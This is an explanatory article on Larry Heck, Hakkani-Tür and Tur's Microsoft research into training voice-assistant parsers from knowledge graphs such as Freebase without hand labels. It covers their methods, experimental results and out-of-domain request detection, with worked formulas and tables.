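# Larry Heck on grounding conversational systems in knowledge graphs

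## What problem were Heck and his colleagues trying to solve?

Larry Heck, Dilek Hakkani-Tür, Gokhan Tur and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to reduce the cost of building a voice assistant that could handle more than a few subjects. Between 2012 and 2014 they developed ways of grounding such assistants in a knowledge graph, which means connecting the words of a user's request to a large database of facts about people, films, companies and other things. They used the database to train a program to recognise film titles, directors' names and the relations between them in ordinary requests, without anyone having to label example sentences by hand.

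Heck joined Microsoft in 2009, became chief scientist of its speech products and later moved to Microsoft Research. According to Microsoft Research's *Anticipating More from Cortana*, he started the company's personal-assistant effort that year and planned what became Cortana with his colleague Zig Serafin. He calls himself a co-founder of Cortana in his biography, *Larry P. Heck*. He came to Microsoft from Yahoo, where he was responsible for the quality of search and advertising, and the Microsoft work uses search logs throughout. He led dialogue research at Google from 2014 to 2017, then ran Viv Labs and the North American side of Samsung's Bixby assistant until 2021. Since then he has been a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He told the Georgia Research Alliance, which helped recruit him, that his AI Virtual Assistant (AVA) Lab there is trying to build an on-screen digital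 human that people can talk to freely.

Heck, Hakkani-Tür and Tur took turns leading their joint research at Microsoft. Tur led the first paper, *Exploiting the Semantic Web for Unsupervised Natural Language Semantic Parsing* (with Jeong and colleagues, 2012), on learning from search queries. Later that year, Heck and Hakkani-Tür published *Exploiting the Semantic Web for Unsupervised Spoken Language Understanding*, on working out what a user wants. In 2013, Hakkani-Tür led *Using a knowledge graph and query click logs for unsupervised learning of relation detection*, and Heck led the paper that was broadest in scope, *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Web-Scale Unsupervised Semantic Parsing*, both written by all three. Hakkani-Tür also led *Probabilistic Enrichment of Knowledge Graph Entities for Relation Detection in Conversational Understanding* (with Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2014).

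### How an assistant of about 2012 worked

Voice assistants of that period were chains of separate programs, each working on the previous one's output. In the slides for their 2013 talk, Heck and his colleagues used the example request "when was james cameron's avatar released".

First, a speech recogniser turned the sound into a string of words. The recogniser in the group's 2013 experiments made about one error for every five words.

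Next came spoken language understanding, which turns the recognised words into a structured request that a program can act on. The system chose a domain, the broad subject (here, films), and an intent, what the user wants done (here, finding a release date). It also filled slots, the labelled pieces of information in the request. The movie-name slot received "avatar" and the director-name slot "james cameron". To fill slots, the system tagged every word. In "show me recent action movies by james cameron", the word "recent" gets a tag for the start of a date and "action" one for the start of a genre. "James" starts a director's name and "cameron" continues it. The remaining words get a tag showing that they belong to no slot.

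A dialogue manager then decided how to handle the structured request, such as by asking the user a question or querying a back-end database. For the Avatar request, the query retrieves the release date of the film with that title and director. Freebase, the public database used in most of the group's experiments, listed the date as 10 December 2009.

Understanding a request and looking up the answer can fail separately. Hakkani-Tür and her co-authors illustrated the first failure with the request "I want to see something with Brad Pitt". The database lists Pitt as both an actor and a producer, and a system that picks the wrong role sends the wrong query, however good the data. The Microsoft experiments measured the labelling of requests, which can be correct even when the system returns a wrong date because of an error in the database.

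### Rules and statistics in the air-travel project

Much of this design goes back to the Airline Travel Information System (ATIS), a project that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the early 1990s. People asked about flights in their own words, such as "I want to fly to Boston from New York next week", and the system had to pull out the destination, the origin and the date.

Heck and Hakkani-Tür described two approaches among the ATIS teams. Some teams wrote rules that mapped a sentence to its logical form, a formula that names a relation and the things it connects. For example, "John loves Mary" becomes Love(John, Mary). Other teams trained statistical classifiers on requests that people had labelled with intents and slots. The statistical systems were more accurate and flexible, and they gradually replaced the rule-based ones. Heck and Hakkani-Tür thought this happened because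 the intents and slots were specific to air travel and there were enough labelled examples.

By 2010, systems had little room left to improve on the ATIS test. In *What's Left to Be Understood in ATIS?*, Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck noted that recent systems had error rates below 5% on both intents and slots. But the test set still contained kinds of request that the training data lacked, and they called for larger labelled datasets from harder tasks. Two years later, the same three researchers were looking for a way to do without labelled data.

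### Why the approach did not scale

Building a system that understood flight requests did little to help developers build one for another subject. Tur and colleagues wrote that, for each new domain, a developer had to define the slots, gather relevant requests, label them, and evaluate the resulting model. The ATIS participants had worked through a few thousand sentences to arrive at 79 slots in 44 categories. A film assistant needs slots for actors, directors, genres and release dates, so its developer has to start again.

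Tur and his co-authors called the hand labelling "very expensive and time consuming". Somebody also has to keep gazetteers current. These are lists of names of one type, such as all film titles, and statistical systems work better with them. Gathering requests was a particular problem for narrow subjects; the paper's examples are fly-fishing and ancient books.

Even within a familiar domain, the system could handle only what its developers had anticipated. Heck and Hakkani-Tür gave the example of a user who asks "Did Avatar get any of the Oscars?" when the assistant covers film directors but not awards.

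The growth of mobile services made these problems more urgent. In *Distributed Open-Domain Conversational Understanding Framework with Domain Independent Extractors*, Li, Tur and colleagues (2014) pointed out that a centralised assistant also fixes which company serves each request, so adding a competing provider is slow and expensive too. They proposed a different architecture, whereas Heck proposed changing the source of the training material. In the slides for *Conversational Knowledge Graphs* (2014), Heck contrasted a "deep and narrow" strategy with a "shallow and broad" one, and said he wanted systems with both depth and breadth. He compared the assistants of the time to the Yahoo directory of the mid-1990s, which organised the web into categories and became unwieldy as the web grew, until search engines replaced it.

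### Knowledge graphs and the "schema for the web"

A knowledge graph is a database of typed things, called entities, joined by named relations. Each fact is a triple (h, r, t), which links a head entity h to a tail entity t through a relation r. The group's standard example is (Avatar, directed by, James Cameron). Formally, a graph K = (E, R) consists of a set of entities E and a set of relations R.

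Heck and Hakkani-Tür recognised the triple as a simple logical form, like those used in rule-based systems. Directed By(Avatar, James Cameron) has the same structure as Love(John, Mary). The quantity was new. In their 2013 slides, Heck and his co-authors put the size of knowledge graphs at more than 500 million entities and 20 billion facts.

That figure describes knowledge graphs in general, and the slides name several, including Microsoft's Satori and Google's Knowledge Graph. Google (2012) reported that its graph held more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts. Freebase held almost 50 million entities, about a tenth as many, and just over 3 billion facts when Google closed it to editing in 2015, according to Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues (2016), in *From Freebase to Wikidata*. The group's film experiments used one part of Freebase.

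The argument depended more on the structure of knowledge graphs than on their size. Every knowledge graph has a schema, which specifies the types of entity that exist and the relations that can hold between them. In Freebase, the film type had 56 related entity types, including director, cast and release date. These are nearly the same slots that a developer of a film assistant would otherwise have to define by hand. Freebase had similar specifications for subjects from "American Football" to "Zoos and Aquariums". Heck and his colleagues called knowledge graphs a scalable "schema for the web" because a developer could take the slots for a new domain from the graph. The large search companies were also promoting a shared schema through schema.org, a vocabulary from 2011 that website owners can use to mark up the facts on their pages.

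Tur and colleagues also saw an advantage in having the understanding component and the database share one schema. Nobody then has to translate between them, which removes a common source of inconsistency.

Some requests, however, correspond to nothing in a graph of facts, such as "movies that will keep me up all night", which Tur and colleagues left for future work. Hakkani-Tür and colleagues counted such cases among film requests they had crowdsourced. Freebase did not cover 9.4% of the test requests, such as "add this movie to my queue".

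A schema also supplies only the slots. The developer still needs labelled sentences, which the group obtained by matching the graph's facts against Wikipedia articles and search queries. They called the result unsupervised because nobody labelled sentences for the task, although people had built the graph, written the articles and typed the queries.

### What became of Freebase

Metaweb launched Freebase in 2007 as an open database that anyone could edit, and Google bought the company in 2010. According to *freebase-triples* (2017), a guide to the Freebase data files, Google announced in December 2014 that it would close the service and offer the data to Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's equivalent project. Editing ended on 31 March 2015. On 2 May 2016, Jason Douglas told users in *So long and thanks for all the data!* (2016) that Google was shutting down Freebase and its programming interfaces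 that day. The last copy of the data is still available from Google's *Data Dumps* page, but Google no longer maintains it.

Outsiders found faults in Freebase's data when they inspected it for the move to Wikidata. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues, who worked on the transfer, report that the Wikidata community judged the overall quality too low for a direct import. For example, the city of Boston had the type "person", and a small French town had a country code. Freebase also rarely recorded where a fact came from, while Wikidata's editors expect a reference for each statement. The team therefore built a tool that let volunteers approve or reject statements one at a time. By January 2016, volunteers had made about 90,000 decisions, and more than 14 million statements were waiting in the tool.

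A few wrong entries in a graph probably do little harm when a program learns from millions of them how people talk about films. But when an assistant reads its answer from a single entry, it passes any error in that entry on to the user.

### How the group measured success

To score slot filling, the researchers compared a system's labels with labels that people had given to the same test sentences. Their usual yardstick was the F-measure, which combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the system's labels that are right. Recall (R) is the share of the true labels that the system finds. The F-measure is their harmonic mean:

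F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a set of film requests contains 10 true slots, and a system produces 8 labels, 6 of which are right. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, recall is 6/10, or 60%, and the F-measure is about 67%.

The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. *Up* is the title of a 2009 film, so a program that tags every phrase that matches a complete list of film titles will also tag the "up" in requests unrelated to the film. Suppose such a program produces 40 labels for the same 10 slots and gets 9 right. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 22.5%. The ordinary average of the two is 56%, while the F-measure is 36%. An F-measure of 100% would mean only that the system labelled the requests as the human annotators did.

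### Two meanings of "grounding"

Researchers who study conversation use "grounding" in two senses. In the summer-school course *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, Jokinen and Traum (2026) call them knowledge grounding and conversational grounding.

Knowledge grounding ties what a system understands or says to an outside source. One failure on their list is a language model that suggested San Francisco restaurants for the Tokyo waterfront. Conversational grounding is how two speakers establish that they understand each other. In the scheme that Jokinen and Traum teach, a remark that gets no response counts as unacknowledged, a request for repair signals a misunderstanding, and an acknowledgement or a repetition signals agreement. An assistant that answers the Avatar question with "the James Cameron film?" is doing conversational grounding, and when it looks up the date it is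 doing knowledge grounding. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, since two speakers can understand each other and still agree on a false date.

Heck's work at Microsoft falls under knowledge grounding, although he and his co-authors described it as "exploiting" and "leveraging" graphs. Retrieval-augmented generation, the current practice of fetching text or data for a language model before it answers, is also knowledge grounding. Some of Heck's recent research is closer to the conversational sense of grounding. In a 2026 interview with the Georgia Research Alliance, he described finding and controlling "conversational moves" inside language models so that a digital avatar and a person might reach what he called a "meeting of the minds".

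## How can a knowledge graph train a parser without hand-labelled examples?

A knowledge graph records that James Cameron directed *Titanic*, but it contains no examples of people asking about him. The Microsoft researchers therefore used known facts about each film to label search queries in 2012 and Wikipedia articles in 2013. They then trained a semantic parser on the labelled text. In their papers, this is mostly a program that finds the entities in a sentence and assigns each one to a slot.

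### Labelling search queries from clicked pages

Tur and colleagues began with the pages that people clicked after a search. Suppose someone types "2012 movie the hunger games by gary ross" and clicks on the film's page at IMDb, an online film database. Such pages have a fixed layout, so a program can extract the title, director and cast with simple patterns. Search companies already extracted facts from pages like these to fill their knowledge graphs. The program looks for the same names in the query and labels "the hunger games" as a film title and "gary ross" as a director.

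The researchers threw away queries that they could not label in this way, including misspelt ones such as "the hunger games by gary roos". They had so many that they saw no need to correct the spelling. This left 287,216 queries, with labels for films, actors, directors and characters. Most were just keywords. Only 48,364 contained an unlabelled function word, which made them slightly more like natural language, and only 3,925 were grammatical sentences such as "who directed avatar".

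They tested the resulting parsers on about 300 natural-language requests about films. Training on the 48,364 sentence-like queries gave an F-measure of 57.73%. Training on all the queries gave 48.94%, and training on the grammatical ones alone gave 33.63%, so both the style and the amount of text seem to have mattered. A supervised parser trained on about 2,400 hand-labelled requests reached 64.26%, though it was slightly worse at finding actors' names.

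Tur and his co-authors then tried to adapt the query-trained parser to natural requests. They used it to label the 2,400 training requests, ignoring the human labels, and retrained it on these requests and the queries. The score rose to 60.03%, which closed 35% of the gap to the supervised parser.

The supervised parser also had trouble with unfamiliar language. It scored 23.86% on a set of held-out search queries, while the parser trained on sentence-like queries scored 85.25%.

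### Crawling the graph from *Titanic*

The 2012 method needs a log of what people searched for and clicked. Heck and colleagues started instead from the graph and looked for text about the things in it. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a type of entity to start from, which the authors call the central pivot node. For a film assistant this is the film type, and *Titanic* is one of its entities.
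2. Fetch documents about each entity. Freebase links *Titanic* to its Wikipedia article, and a web search can supply more.
3. List the names that the graph connects directly to *Titanic*, such as James Cameron and Kate Winslet. Label these names wherever they occur in the documents.
4. Compile gazetteers of all films, all actors, all directors and so on. Mark the same documents again with these much longer lists.
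5. Follow the graph one relation further, for example from *Titanic* to James Cameron to his nationality, and label those names too. Continue outwards until the parser stops improving on a held-out set of sentences.
6. Move to a neighbouring type, such as director, and repeat the procedure.

In the slides for their 2013 talk, Heck and colleagues showed the third step on the start of a sentence about *Titanic*. In plain words, the tags were:

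| Word | Meaning of its tag |
|---|---|
| Titanic | start of a film title |
| stars | no slot |
| Leonardo | start of an actor's name |
| Dicaprio | continues the actor's name |
| and | no slot |
| Kate | start of an actor's name |
| Winslet | continues the actor's name |
| as | no slot |

Matches with the short list in step 3 are reliable enough to serve as the correct answers during training. In an article about *Titanic*, for example, "James Cameron" almost certainly refers to the film's director. The long lists in step 4 are less reliable, because a list of every film title matches many phrases that are not film titles, but they also cover films that the training articles never mention. The parser therefore receives matches with the long lists only as clues, and learns from the training text how much weight to give them.

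Labels made by exact matching still contain errors. If the graph has only the full name "James Cameron", a later mention of "Cameron" gets no label, and a mention of the ship Titanic may get the label for the film. Freebase listed Cameron as director, producer and writer of *Avatar*, so his name alone does not show which role a sentence is about. Heck and his co-authors described their labels as high in precision and recall, but gave no figure for either.

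Researchers now call this way of making training data distant supervision. In *Towards DS-NER*, Ding, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human ones on two standard text collections. Labels made by matching text against a knowledge base had an F-measure of 70.97% on one and 52.45% on the other. The most common error was a missing label on a real entity, which teaches a parser to treat a name as ordinary text. The *Titanic* procedure probably confuses fewer names, because it compares each article only with facts about its own subject, but it also misses names that the graph lacks.

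### How the parser chooses tags

Heck and his co-authors trained a conditional random field (CRF), a statistical model for labelling sequences that Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira introduced in *Conditional Random Fields*. Sutton and McCallum (2010) explain in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* that the method suits problems with many unknowns that depend on one another. Tags depend on one another in this way. For example, "cameron" can continue a director's name only if the word before it is also part of that name. A CRF therefore scores a complete sequence of tags at once.

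For a sequence of words X and a sequence of tags Y, the model gives the probability

P(Y | X) = (1 / Z(X)) · exp( Σₜ Σₖ λₖ fₖ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ, X, t) )

Here t is a position in the sentence, yₜ is the tag there and yₜ₋₁ is the tag before it. Each feature fₖ is a test that gives 1 or 0. One feature might give 1 when the previous word is "by" and the current tag opens a director's name. Training sets the weight λₖ, which is large and positive when the feature is good evidence for the tag. Z(X) is the sum of the exponential terms for every possible tag sequence, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

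If a sentence had only two possible taggings, with total weights of 3 and 1, the first would have a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 88%. But with four slots there are nine tags, so the eight-word request "show me recent action movies by james cameron" has 9⁸, or about 43 million, possible taggings. Because each feature depends only on neighbouring tags, the Viterbi algorithm can find the most probable tagging without scoring them all.

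The formula treats a match with a gazetteer as one more feature. *Towards Unsupervised Spoken Language Understanding* (Tur, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with the request "flights from boston to new york today". A list of cities marks Boston and New York in the same way, so the parser has to use the surrounding words to work out which is the departure city and which is the arrival city.

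### Removing titles such as "Up"

Long lists help only if most of their matches are real, and most matches for titles such as *Up* are not. In *Learning Weighted Entity Lists from Web Click Logs for Spoken Language Understanding*, Hillard, Celikyilmaz and colleagues had used search logs to give a title a higher score if people who search for it tend to click on pages about films. According to Hakkani-Tür, Tür and Celikyilmaz (2012), in *Mining Search Query Logs for Spoken Language Understanding*, "gone with the wind" therefore ranks above "up".

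Heck and his colleagues compared the clicks for each name with those for 100,000 random queries, and dropped the names whose clicks looked too much like the random ones. They then labelled 1,000 Wikipedia sentences using only the lists of names. Labelling with the complete lists gave an F-measure of 13.14%. Keeping the best-scoring 60% of names raised this to 32.84%, but keeping only the best 20% lowered it to 16.52%, presumably because this removed too many real names.

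In their 2011 experiment, Tur and colleagues used a crude filter to raise the precision of a list of 148,738 films from 11% to 85%. The filter removed short titles made up of common words.

### Why Wikipedia was poor training for spoken requests

For the main test, Heck and his co-authors imagined a developer building a film-search assistant with no data, labels or schema to start from. They trained parsers on Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 2,000 requests from a film-search application, such as "Find me some chick flicks". The table gives the F-measures. The last column uses the output of a speech recogniser, and the rest use transcripts typed by people.

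| Parser | Film | Actor | Genre | Director | All slots | All slots, recognised speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, words and gazetteers | 51.25% | 86.29% | 93.26% | 64.86% | 66.53% | 60.96% |
| Gazetteers alone | 69.69% | 50.70% | 15.76% | 2.63% | 51.14% | 43.88% |
| Unsupervised, words only | 0.19% | 9.67% | 0.00% | 62.39% | 5.61% | 5.27% |
| With gazetteers | 1.96% | 72.35% | 4.73% | 79.03% | 31.94% | 30.77% |
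| With adaptation | 71.72% | 58.61% | 29.55% | 77.42% | 60.38% | 54.69% |
| With relation templates | – | – | – | 84.62% | 61.02% | 55.40% |

A parser trained only on the words in Wikipedia sentences scored just 5.61%. Wikipedia has sentences like "Meg Ryan starred with Tom Hanks in …", while users of the application say things like "show me some funny flicks with Meg Ryan". Heck and his colleagues concluded that the parser had overfitted, meaning that it relied on the phrases around names in Wikipedia and missed names that appeared without them. Directors' names were the exception, perhaps because people use "directed by" in both articles and requests.

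Adding gazetteers as features raised the score to 31.94%, but the gazetteers alone, with no trained model, scored 51.14%. At this stage, training on Wikipedia lowered the score overall because the parser had learned to ignore many correct matches.

### Adapting to the way people ask

Heck and his colleagues dealt with the mismatch by adding 2,000 requests from the film-search application, none of them in the test set, to the training data. They labelled these requests with the gazetteers alone, then trained a new parser on them and 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that the existing parser had labelled. Nobody labelled any of these sentences by hand. The F-measure almost doubled, to 60.38%.

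Film titles accounted for most of the change, with their score rising from 1.96% to 71.72%. The gazetteers alone scored only slightly lower, so they probably produced most of that gain. The score for actors fell from 72.35% to 58.61%. Wikipedia helped most clearly with directors, where the gazetteers alone scored 2.63% and the adapted parser scored 77.42%.

The last improvement came from templates for the relation between a film and its director. Each template consists of a film title, a phrase meaning "directed by", and a director, as in "the movie Avatar was directed by James Cameron". If the parser identifies the title with high confidence and the phrase matches, the template can supply a director's name that the parser missed. In slides for a 2014 lecture, Heck described this as a way to "repair" missing entities.

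The templates extended the group's work on detecting relations. For an earlier version of that work, Heck and Hakkani-Tür searched the web for pairs of connected names, such as "Life is Beautiful" and "Roberto Benigni", and collected the phrases that joined them. They scored each phrase p by how clearly it pointed to one relation:

s(p) = P(rel₁ | p) − P(rel₂ | p)

Here rel₁ and rel₂ are the phrase's most probable and second most probable relations. A phrase that means "director" 90% of the time and "producer" 5% of the time scores 0.85. If the split is 50% and 45%, the phrase scores only 0.05 and is of little use as a template.

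With templates for "directed by" alone, the score for directors rose from 77.42% to 84.62%. The overall score rose by less than one point, to 61.02%, which suggests directors made up a small share of the slots in the test.

### How close did it come to supervised training?

Heck and his co-authors wrote that their method nearly matched supervised training. The overall scores support this, differing by about 5.5 percentage points on both typed transcripts and recognised speech. But the unsupervised parser was about 20 points better than the supervised one on film titles and directors, nearly 28 points worse on actors, and almost 64 points worse on genres. Given a request for "action movies by james cameron", it would probably find the director and miss the genre. A different mix of requests could have produced a much larger overall gap, or none.

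The supervised parser was also a fairly weak baseline for film titles. It scored 51.25% even though it had gazetteers, which scored 69.69% on their own. A supervised parser that made better use of the gazetteers would have been harder to match.

Genres are difficult partly because people say "chick flicks" or "funny flicks" instead of using the names in the database. Some names are also ambiguous. Wang, Heck and Hakkani-Tür (2016), in *Leveraging Semantic Web Search and Browse Sessions for Multi-Turn Spoken Dialog Systems*, point out that "Disney" is a genre in "Disney movie" but part of a place name in "Disney world".

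Wang and her co-authors trained their models on web search sessions, each a series of searches and clicks by one person. They used earlier steps in a session to help decide whether a name referred to, for example, a film or an actor. Their best model scored 95.12% on actors and 92.01% on directors in requests to a Netflix search application, well above the 2013 results. It was still poor on genres, at 33.70%, and slightly worse than the 2013 parser on film titles.

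The test sentences were probably different, so the comparison is rough. But in the same experiment, looking names up in a gazetteer scored 91.83% on directors, while the equivalent figure in the 2013 paper was 2.63%. Since two versions of a simple lookup differed that much, the 2013 scores may reflect the lists and the test sentences as much as learning from a graph.

### The limits of "unsupervised" and "web-scale"

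The 2013 paper describes a parser that requires "no data collection, and no manual annotations", and Heck repeated this claim in the abstract of his 2014 lecture. The training sentences needed no manual annotation, but the claim about data collection needs qualifying, because adaptation relied on 2,000 requests from the target application. Without them, the score was 31.94%. A developer with a new product would have to find such requests, although unlabelled ones are much cheaper than labelled ones.

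The method also depends on search logs, which the researchers used to clean the gazetteers. Hakkani-Tür and colleagues described learning from these logs as "implicit crowd-sourcing", because millions of people provide the evidence by clicking. They acknowledged that access to the logs was a problem for researchers outside the large search companies, and suggested that others could collect similar data through a mobile app or a small search engine.

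"Web-scale" describes what the procedure could cover. Heck and his colleagues wrote of thousands of domains and hundreds of millions of relations, but they tested only one domain, films, and four of Freebase's 56 slots for it. All the reported results use first-order relations, so they do not show whether step 5 helps. They also do not show how well a parser works after the crawl in step 6 has moved on to other subjects. Films were a favourable choice because the domain has a detailed schema, long Wikipedia articles and plenty of searches. A subject such as fly-fishing is likely to have a less detailed schema, shorter articles and fewer searches.

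### Labelling from knowledge bases today

Developers can now often avoid building a training set for each new slot. In *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke (2025) used language models that take speech as input and can fill slots absent from their training data. They improved the results substantially by changing the training data and the models' design.

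Knowledge bases remain useful for labelling text in languages that have little labelled data. Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, built a dataset for Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. They followed links from Wikipedia articles to Wikidata and used the entries there to label names as people, places, organisations or dates. After some further automatic labelling, they had 74,710 sentences, many with missing or wrong labels. Two native speakers checked 500 of the sentences and approved only 182.

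Plum and his co-authors therefore used language models to decide which sentences to keep. GPT-5's verdict matched the native speakers' final verdict on 405 of the 500 sentences, while the two speakers had initially agreed with each other on 414. The filtered dataset contains 28,866 sentences, about five times as many as the existing hand-labelled one. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that gave the same verdicts as GPT-5, could check the whole collection for about $25.

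## How does the graph affect what the assistant answers, and when it declines?

After a parser finds "james cameron" in a request, the assistant still has to detect the relations, such as "directed by", that indicate what the user wants to know about him. It then uses them to query a database. In the Microsoft group's design, the knowledge graph both helps to train the system and supplies the answers. Heck and Hakkani-Tür also used the graph to train a system to recognise requests it should decline.

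### From a request to an answer

Hakkani-Tür and colleagues illustrated the route in 2014 with the request "Show me horror movies by Steven Spielberg". A classifier first detects two relations, a film's genre and its director. Each relation corresponds to a triple with gaps in it: (?movie, genre, ?genre) and (?movie, directed by, ?director). The system looks in the request for words to fill the gaps and finds "horror" and "Steven Spielberg". It then writes a query in SPARQL, the standard language for searching databases of triples. In simplified form, the query is:

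```
SELECT ?movie WHERE {
  ?movie  film.genre        "horror" .
  ?movie  film.directed_by  "Steven Spielberg" .
}
```

The database returns every film for which it holds both triples. For example, if it contains (Jaws, genre, horror) and (Jaws, directed by, Steven Spielberg), it returns *Jaws*.

The same relation can lead to different queries. The patent *Unsupervised relation detection model training* (Hakkani-Tür, Tur and Heck, 2018) compares a request for films by Roberto Benigni with a question about who directed his film *Life is Beautiful*. Both involve the director relation, but the first query must return films and the second a person.

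A query can still return useful results after some mistakes. If the system detects the genre relation but misses the word "horror", the database lists Spielberg's films with their genres. Hakkani-Tür and her co-authors thought this would help an assistant recover from the error. If the system also misses the genre relation, the user presumably gets all of Spielberg's films, with no sign that the assistant ignored part of the request.

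The researchers did not test this, but the design implies that a wrong answer comes either from misreading the request or from an error or gap in the graph. Every film the system lists comes from the graph, so it does not make up facts as a language model does when it hallucinates. But gaps in the graph can be hard to notice. If the genre triple for *Jaws* is missing, the user gets a list of horror films that looks complete but omits *Jaws*.

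### One schema for the parser and the database

Some misreadings happen because the parser and the database have different schemas. For example, a developer might define a single slot for people, while the database distinguishes actors, directors and producers. The assistant can then send the wrong query even if the parser labels "brad pitt" correctly.

In 2012, Tur and colleagues avoided such mismatches by using one schema to extract facts from web pages and to label requests. Hakkani-Tür, Heck and Tur went further in 2013 by proposing to rely on the meanings already defined in the graph instead of building a model for each application. In their patent, they called this a "radical departure from the state of the art" and wrote that it guaranteed consistency with the database by definition.

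A shared schema guarantees only that "produced by" refers to the same relation in the parser and the database. The parser can still choose "produced by" when the user meant "acted in". The approach also makes the quality of the database more important, since an assistant built on Freebase would inherit its errors. The inventors acknowledged that the approach shifts work from parsing language to filling the knowledge base, which they expected developers to do from existing structured sources.

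### Learning how people express a relation

The classifier needs examples of the words people use for each relation. The 2013 method extended the group's earlier technique of searching the web for pairs of connected names. A program keeps the snippets that contain both names, then analyses the grammar of each snippet to find the shortest phrase that connects the names. From "James Cameron directed Titanic and he did the best job you could ask for", it keeps only "James Cameron directed Titanic". Replacing the names with their types gives a general pattern, "[director] directed [film]".

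The program also collects search queries that contain at least one of the two names and led people to the same web pages.

A snippet often needs more than one label. A search for a director and his film returned the sentence "A Florida Enchantment is a silent film directed by and starring Sidney Drew", which also expresses the film's cast and genre. The inventors described two ways to add the missing labels. The program can look up all the graph's facts about the film and add a label for each one that appears in the snippet. It can also train a classifier on the first set of labels, use it to find more relations, and train again.

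They tested the method on 1,200 requests, using about 178,000 patterns for seven relations: director, star, release date, language, genre, country and age rating. The best model trained without hand labels had an average F-measure of 59.9% across the seven relations, a figure Hakkani-Tür and colleagues also reported in 2013. A supervised model trained on 2,334 hand-labelled examples scored 59.3%. On all 20 relations in the test data, the supervised model did slightly better, scoring 47.6% to the other model's 45.5%. The material the group had mined did not include some of these relations, such as reviews and running times.

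Most of the success came from the web snippets, which scored 59.6% without the search queries. The queries alone scored 43.2%. The inventors suggested that the queries scored lower because people often type just the names and leave out the words that express a relation.

Questions such as "Who directed Avatar" need a different kind of example because the answer, the director's name, does not appear in the question. Pasupat and Hakkani-Tür (2015), in *Unsupervised relation detection using automatic alignment of query patterns*, found such examples in click logs by starting from one entity instead of a pair. As Microsoft's patent *Semantic entity relation detection classifier training* explains, most people who search for "who directed avatar" click on a page about the film, but a few click on a page about James Cameron. His name is missing from the query, so the program treats him as the probable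 answer and labels the query with the relation between him and the film. The classifier had an F-measure of 55.5% without hand-labelled data. These relations are especially important for the final answer because they determine which fact the assistant looks up.

### Choosing between actor and producer

Even when the assistant finds the right name, it still has to choose between that person's roles, as with Brad Pitt the actor and producer. The simplest method that Hakkani-Tür and her co-authors tried in 2014 counts how often each role occurs in the graph:

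P(t | e) = C(e, t) / Σₖ C(e, k)

Here C(e, t) is the number of times entity e appears in role t, and the sum runs over all its roles. If the graph lists Pitt as the producer of 15 films and an actor in 45, "producer" gets a weight of 15/60, or 0.25, and "actor" gets 0.75. The assistant therefore treats the request as one for films he acted in.

These counts are reliable only if the graph is reasonably complete, so the researchers also estimated weights from text. In the more successful version, they fitted a topic model to 592,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles about films. A topic model groups words that tend to occur together. The graph supplied each person's possible roles, and the surrounding words determined how likely each role was.

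They tested the weights on crowdsourced film requests with a list of about 820,000 Freebase entities. The table gives the F-measures for detecting relations. The middle column gives the scores after they used a method's predictions to label other requests and trained a classifier on those requests.

| Entity list | No training | Trained on its own guesses | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
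| None | – | – | 84.1% |
| Unweighted | 21.2% | – | 82.3% |
| Weighted by counts in Freebase | 34.6% | 38.3% | 85.4% |
| Weighted from Wikipedia | 34.0% | 37.3% | 84.9% |

Without training, the unweighted method adds every possible role of every name it matches, so it produces many false relations. Weighting raised its score from 21.2% to 34.6%, a large improvement but still too low for a usable assistant. Human-labelled examples contributed far more than the graph did. When a classifier was trained on the words of labelled requests, adding the unweighted list made it worse, while adding the weighted list improved it slightly.

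Weights based on counts also don't depend on the request. For "films produced by Brad Pitt", the untrained method would still choose "actor" because that is his most common role. A trained classifier can learn that "produced by" matters more.

The Wikipedia weights covered only 22% of the entities but performed almost as well as the Freebase counts. Adding the remaining entities did not help, probably because people rarely ask about obscure names.

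### Recognising requests the assistant cannot handle

Some requests have no answer in the graph, however well the system understands them, such as the 9.4% of film requests that Freebase did not cover. Tur, Deoras and Hakkani-Tür wrote in *Detecting Out-Of-Domain Utterances Addressed to a Virtual Personal Assistant* that virtual assistants of the time usually fell back on a web search in such cases, and that users usually do not know an assistant is limited to certain domains. Hakkani-Tür, Celikyilmaz and colleagues looked for intents that developers had not anticipated in *A Weakly-Supervised Approach for Discovering New User Intents from Search Query Logs*.

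An assistant has to detect that a request is beyond it before it can fall back on a search or say that it cannot help. Heck and Hakkani-Tür studied this problem in 2012. A film application can reject a question about hotels fairly easily, because the question contains words that rarely occur in requests about films. If the application covers only showtimes, a question about a film's box-office revenue is harder to reject, because requests about revenue and showtimes both mention films and their titles. Heck and Hakkani-Tür suggested replying to the revenue question with "I'm sorry. I don't know the box office revenue for avatar".

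Their detector gives a request X one score for each intent that the application supports, and another score from a background model of unsupported requests. It then compares the best supported intent with the background:

Λ(X) = max S_z − S_b

S_z is the score for supported intent z, and S_b is the background score. The system accepts the request if Λ(X) is above a chosen threshold and rejects it otherwise.

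To train the background model, developers need examples of requests the application cannot handle. Heck and Hakkani-Tür obtained them from relations in the graph that the application did not support, such as a company's founder. They searched the web for pairs of connected names and collected 23,561 phrases, including "Who is the founder of" followed by a company name.

A strict threshold rejects more requests that the assistant could have handled, while a lenient one accepts more that it cannot. The researchers expressed the trade-off as an expected cost:

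C = C_miss · P_supported · P_miss + C_fa · P_unsupported · P_fa

P_supported and P_unsupported are the proportions of supported and unsupported requests. P_miss is the chance of rejecting a supported request, and P_fa is the chance of a false acceptance, which means accepting an unsupported one. C_miss and C_fa are the penalties for the two errors. Heck and Hakkani-Tür considered false acceptances worse for many applications because they typically lead the system to take a wrong action, whereas after a miss it only asks the user to try again.

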